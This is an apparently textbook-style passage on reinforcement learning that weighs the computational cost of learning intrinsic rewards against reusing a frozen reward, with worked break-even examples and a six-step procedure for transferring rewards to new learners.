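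In the board game Othello, agents that learned their reward also did better than those that did not when Bratman and colleagues compared them with equal time per decision. They did so even though learning the reward nearly doubled the time per decision for a planner that simulated 500 continuations up to 25 moves deep. These rewards had only 64 weights, one for each square of the standard board. A large reward network that needs thousands of training runs is unlikely to bring enough benefit within one lifetime to justify the computation.

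Such a reward has to earn back its cost through reuse. Bratman and colleagues note that even weak mitigation can be worthwhile if the designer spreads the search cost over extended use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search costs 1,200 hours of computation, and that a new learner needs the following time to reach a target score:

| Reward used in training | Hours per agent |
|---|---|
| Extrinsic reward alone | 10 |
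| Source learner's reward, frozen | 7 |
| Reward learned for the new learner | 4 |

Relearning saves 6 hours per agent compared with the extrinsic reward and breaks even after 200 agents. But the frozen reward is already available and saves 3 of those hours, so relearning saves only 3 more and takes 400 agents to break even. If adjusting the frozen reward brings the total to 6 hours per agent, including the time spent on the adjustment, the break-even point rises to 600 agents. In general, the break-even point is the search time divided by the time relearning saves per agent over the best option that doesn't need a new search.

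How closely a reward is coupled to its learner can also determine whether learning one is worthwhile. Suppose five teams with different learners each plan to train 100 agents, and searching for a reward takes 1,200 hours. If one reward gave every team the full benefit, it would save each team 600 hours, or 3,000 in total. If it helped only the team that learned it, it would save 600 hours, half of what the search took, so no team could justify its own search. If the other four teams got half the benefit, the total saving would be 1,800 hours, and one shared search would save more hours than it took.

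Relearning can still fail because a noisy search may miss a good reward, as Booth and colleagues' search did at a discount factor of 0.8. It is therefore sensible to include the old reward and the extrinsic reward among the candidates, and to retest the finalists on fresh seeds.

### A decision procedure

1. List the source learner's discount, learning rate, reward scale, normalisation and length of training, along with the inputs that the reward needs. Match these settings where possible. If the new learner can't supply an input, skip the frozen test.
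2. Train the new learner on the extrinsic reward alone and on the frozen reward at several scales, with equal tuning effort. Score every run by extrinsic return. If the extrinsic reward alone is good enough, use it. In the invented example, ten runs of each kind would take 170 hours at a single scale, far less than a new search.
3. If the frozen reward brings a clear gain and no run fails badly, use it. Consider relearning only if the number of planned agents exceeds the break-even point.
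4. If the gain is small or negative, try adjusting the reward, provided that the new learner earns at least some extrinsic reward. Start one set of runs from the old reward and another from a neutral one. Before giving the adjusted reward to further agents, freeze it and train fresh copies on it.
5. If adjustment fails, compare the cost of relearning with the cost of a stronger learner. If several kinds of learner will use the new reward, include them in the outer loop or consider learning a potential.
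6. After the transfer, keep measuring extrinsic return throughout training, and keep a few agents on the extrinsic reward alone for comparison. If intrinsic return rises while extrinsic return falls, stop and go back to the last policy that scored well. Repeat the test after any change to the learner, including a longer training run.
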